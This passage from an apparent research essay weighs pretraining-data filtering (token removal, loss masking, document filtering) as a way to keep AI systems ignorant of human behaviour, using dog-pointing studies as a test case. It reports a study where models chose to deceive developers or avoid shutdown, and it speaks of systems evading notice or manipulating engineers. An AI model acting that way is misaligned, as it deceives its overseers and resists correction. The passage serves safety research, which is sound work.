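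- Token removal also sets mₜ to 0, and replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never receives the words at all.

Loss masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about the masked words from the text around them. Removing the tokens prevents this but leaves gaps in the sentences.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

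compute slowdown = C / C₀(L)

The slowdown is C/C₀(L), where C is the computation spent on the filtered model, L is its loss on medical text, and C₀(L) is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. So after token removal, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. The slowdown grew with model size.

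These ratios are much larger than the differences in loss they reflect, because loss falls slowly as computation rises. If each doubling of computation cut the loss by 3.4 percent, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 56 percent higher, and a 30-fold slowdown a loss about 19 percent higher. Even so, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical examinations. Their performance fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in subjects further from medicine.

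For the same loss of medical knowledge, hiding single tokens did less harm to knowledge of biology than removing whole documents. Medical phrases turn up in documents that are mostly about something else, so a document filter must throw away a lot of biology to catch them all.

### From medicine to human behavior

Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Rathi and Radford tested filtering out knowledge of human behavior, which is probably harder than filtering out dangerous biology or medicine. Those subjects have specialized vocabularies, but people describe behavior in ordinary words. "She waited until he looked away" could be the most useful sentence in a book for a system trying to avoid notice, yet it contains no distinctive term that a keyword list could target. A list that included "wait" and "look" would remove most writing, including zoology that teaches little about people, because accounts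 of animal experiments also describe what the experimenters did.

Rathi and Radford also deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, and even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A builder can compensate by flagging anything remotely suspicious, and a large enough model may still learn the permitted subjects from what is left. But the strictest settings made the models worse at everything.

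O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, and fails on general tendencies such as rudeness. Knowledge of people includes both. One precise finding is that 10-month-olds search in the wrong place when an adult talks to them, and a filter could remove the papers that report it. A sense of when someone is losing patience comes from nearly everything people write, so a filter probably couldn't remove it.

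In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues filtered out text about AI systems, which is closer to a behavioral subject. Their word lists removed 9.30 percent of the pretraining data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They then told the model that it was an AI assistant, described situations to it, and offered it two actions, one of them bad, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time and the filtered one 31 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the filtered model still had some basis for its choices, perhaps from text about other agents. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs to the unfiltered data lowered the figure to 9 percent. The test measured inclination rather than knowledge, so it is only a loose guide, but it gives no sign that deleting 9 percent of a corpus leaves a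 model knowing nothing about the subject.

The builders of a domain-restricted system would therefore do better to assemble its training data from collections they trust, such as protein structures or geological surveys, than to start with web data and remove material about people. Filters would then only need to handle borderline material.

### One pointing trial under four policies

Research on dogs and pointing is borderline material of this sort. Here is an invented account of one trial, modeled on the ManyDogs procedure with eye contact and a friendly voice:

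> The experimenter looks at the dog, says its name and points to the left cup. The dog walks to the left cup and touches it with its nose. Dogs may follow such gestures because people use eye contact to show whom a message is for.

If a filter hides the words that describe the person, this remains:

> ____ the dog, ____. The dog walks to the left cup and touches it with its nose. Dogs may follow such ____ because ____.

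A coded table would reduce the trial to three entries: condition A, side left, choice left. The builder could also keep or drop the whole paper.

| Policy | What is left for learning about dogs | What is left for learning about people |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | What the dog did and what it was responding to | How people direct attention, and a theory of why |
| Drop the paper | Nothing from this study | Nothing from this study |
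| Hide the words about the person | A dog can walk to a cup and touch it | Very little, though the gaps show that something came before the dog moved |
| Keep only the coded table | How often the choice matches an unexplained variable | Almost nothing |

Removing the paper loses some facts that have little to do with people, such as many dogs' strong preference for one side in the ManyDogs study. An AI for designing proteins or predicting crop disease would not need these facts. An AI for training guide dogs would be much worse without them, but it would also need to know about the dogs' handlers. The users who would gain most from this research are mostly those who could not use an AI ignorant of humans.

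Hiding the words about the person is probably the worst of the four options, though it looks like a sensible compromise. A biology paper still has a subject after its medical phrases are removed, but a pointing study loses its independent variable, the gesture that researchers change to see its effect. The remaining text describes dogs walking to cups without showing what they were responding to. The comparison between the two ManyDogs conditions disappears as well, because they differed only in the experimenter's gaze and voice. Even the word "left" causes a problem, because keeping the side the experimenter pointed to lets the system learn that something marks one of the cups, while hiding it makes it impossible to tell a dog that followed the gesture from one that ignored it.

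Loss masking would have nearly the opposite result from token removal. The system would not be trained to predict the word "points," but it would still be trained to predict which cup the dog walks to, and the best clue in the text is where the experimenter pointed. To the extent that dogs follow the gesture, training would reward the system for using that clue, so it would learn what a pointing hand is for as well as learning about dogs. Rathi and Radford mention this weakness of loss masking in general terms. It is much more serious here than in medicine, because the masked words describe a cause and the unmasked words describe its effect.

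A filter can also replace a true statement about people with a false one about animals. Clever Hans nearly always gave the right answer when his questioner knew it, and hardly ever when the questioner did not. If a filter removes everything about the questioner, the remaining text falsely describes a horse that can add, though not reliably.

The coded table avoids this because it contains no claim about what the variable is. Once someone had added the sides from the schedule, a system could use the ManyDogs trials to calculate how often dogs matched the side in each condition, find the dogs with a favorite side, and check whether any of them improved with practice.

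A system that learned only from such a table could find statistical patterns in the results but would have no other information about dogs. It could not predict whether dogs would do better if the experimenter looked at the cup, because no column represents looking. Researchers who hold the key to the codes could use its results, provided they kept the key from the system. Even heading a column "ostensive" instead of "A" would reveal some of what the codes are meant to hide.

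Someone might instead rewrite the account in physical terms, so that a jointed object moves toward the left cup, stops 30 centimeters away for two seconds and withdraws. This removes the person while keeping the variable. But if it matters to dogs that the object is a person's hand, the rewritten version leaves out the explanation for their behavior. The system might also still infer that some creature was moving the object, and so could learn about humans indirectly.

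### How little text can teach a skill

The argument for removing even a small field is that models can learn from small amounts of text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on millions of web pages. They had filtered out non-English pages, but GPT-2 still learned some basic French from occasional phrases in the English ones. Rathi and Radford give this as a reason to filter tokens and not just documents.

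The scraps of French in GPT-2's training data came to about 10 megabytes, according to notes on the GPT-2 paper, or as much text as 15 or so novels. French also shares an alphabet and thousands of words with English, so what GPT-2 had learned from English helped it with French. Research on domestic animals could easily supply as much text about people. If the field consists of 1,000 papers with 50,000 characters each, and a fifth of the text describes people, that is also 10 megabytes. What a system had learned about apes, wolves and crows would likewise help it learn about people, who also have goals, watch one another and compete for food.

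The most worrying recent evidence comes from Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, who repeated the medical experiment with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. They removed the most heavily medical documents, 20 percent of the training text, and then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as unfiltered models did. The largest model needed only 100,000 tokens, or ten papers of 10,000 tokens each. With token-level filtering instead, it needed about 230,000 tokens.

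This result is compatible with Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown because the two measure different things. The slowdown applies to a model that has only the filtered text to learn from, while Glarou and Jaggi's result describes what happens once someone gives a model the missing subject directly. A filter can therefore be very effective while it is intact and still fail quickly when something gets through.

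Ten papers would probably do less harm scattered among billions of other tokens in the original training text than in Glarou and Jaggi's fine-tuning, which concentrated them and used whichever learning rate worked fastest. The model must also have learned some of the style of medical papers, which the unfiltered model had not trained on specifically either. Predicting the next word of a medical article is very different from diagnosing a patient, just as predicting the next word of a dog study is very different from manipulating an engineer.

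Glarou and Jaggi also tested a stronger defense. Every 50 steps during pretraining, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. This method would suit dog research poorly, since the same documents describe both people and dogs, and the model would get worse at predicting both. It also requires exposing the system to the text its builders wanted to keep from it.

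Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) go further in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* and question whether developers should filter at all. They compared ordinary web text with five filtered versions of it. Filtered text was better for small models, but unfiltered text was better for models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training. They studied filters that remove low-quality text, so the result is not an argument against deliberately removing a subject. It does suggest that discarding any document loses something useful, even if the document looks like junk.

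In an experiment relevant to redacted papers, Mohri and colleagues added documents to the training data whose words they had put in random order. Large models trained for long enough predicted normal text better with this material than without it, apparently because shuffled text still shows which words belong together. For example, "Paris" and "France" stay in the same document. A dog study with the experimenter blacked out may likewise keep "leash," "command," "reward" and "obedience" close together, and an AI could learn something about dog owners from that.

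### What the rest of the corpus already teaches

However much a dog study could teach a system that knew nothing about people, it can teach little to one that has read everything else. Mutual information has a version for this. Let P stand for the facts about people that a builder wants to hide, D for the papers on domestic animals and R for the rest of the training text:

I(P; D | R) = H(P | R) − H(P | R, D)

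H(P | R) is the uncertainty about people (P) that remains after a system has trained on the rest of the text (R), and H(P | R, D) is the uncertainty that remains after it has also trained on the domestic-animal papers (D). The difference is how much information about people those papers add. If R is the web, the difference is close to zero, because R already includes the original infant studies that dog researchers cite, the face collections they borrow from, and a few million novels. If R is physics, chemistry and the behavior of wild animals, the difference could be large.

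The sizes involved support the same conclusion. At 50 megabytes, the dog and horse literature comes to about 12.5 million tokens, or roughly one part in 800,000 of a 10-trillion-token collection. If half of that collection describes people and a filter finds 99 percent of it, the 1 percent it misses is 50 billion tokens, 4,000 times the size of the dog and horse literature. Real filters are less accurate. The best classifier that Rathi and Radford built disagreed with their reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, even in a subject with its own vocabulary.

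Builders who start with the web have no reason to worry about horse research until they have removed nearly all other text about people. Those who start with trusted collections face the problem immediately, because a zoology archive may well contain most of their remaining text about people. They also have the most to lose from a few papers, if Glarou and Jaggi's result carries over from medicine.

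Knowledge of animal behavior may not carry over completely to people. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters on data from which they had removed viral proteins. The models did worse on viral proteins and as well as before on nearly everything else, and the effect grew with model size. When the team removed only some families of virus, the harm stayed largely within those families, so knowledge of one family did little to make up for missing data on another. If behavior works the same way, a system could learn a great deal about wolves and remain fairly ignorant of people.

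Their other results are less reassuring. Retraining on the missing viruses restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model. Training the filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, also made it better at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. This closed 63 percent of the gap between its score and the score the unfiltered model had before any such training. Results about proteins may not carry over to knowledge of people, but a builder should not assume that training a filtered model for a specific task, using only permitted subjects, will leave it just as weak on the removed ones.

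Maiwald and colleagues also found that, in a model of 650 million parameters, leaving out only the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11 percent of all entries) harmed viral prediction over 60 percent as much as leaving out every virus and its close relatives (4.8 percent). If the same pattern holds for animal studies, a builder could get most of the benefit of filtering by removing only the papers in which a person is the stimulus and keeping the rest of zoology.
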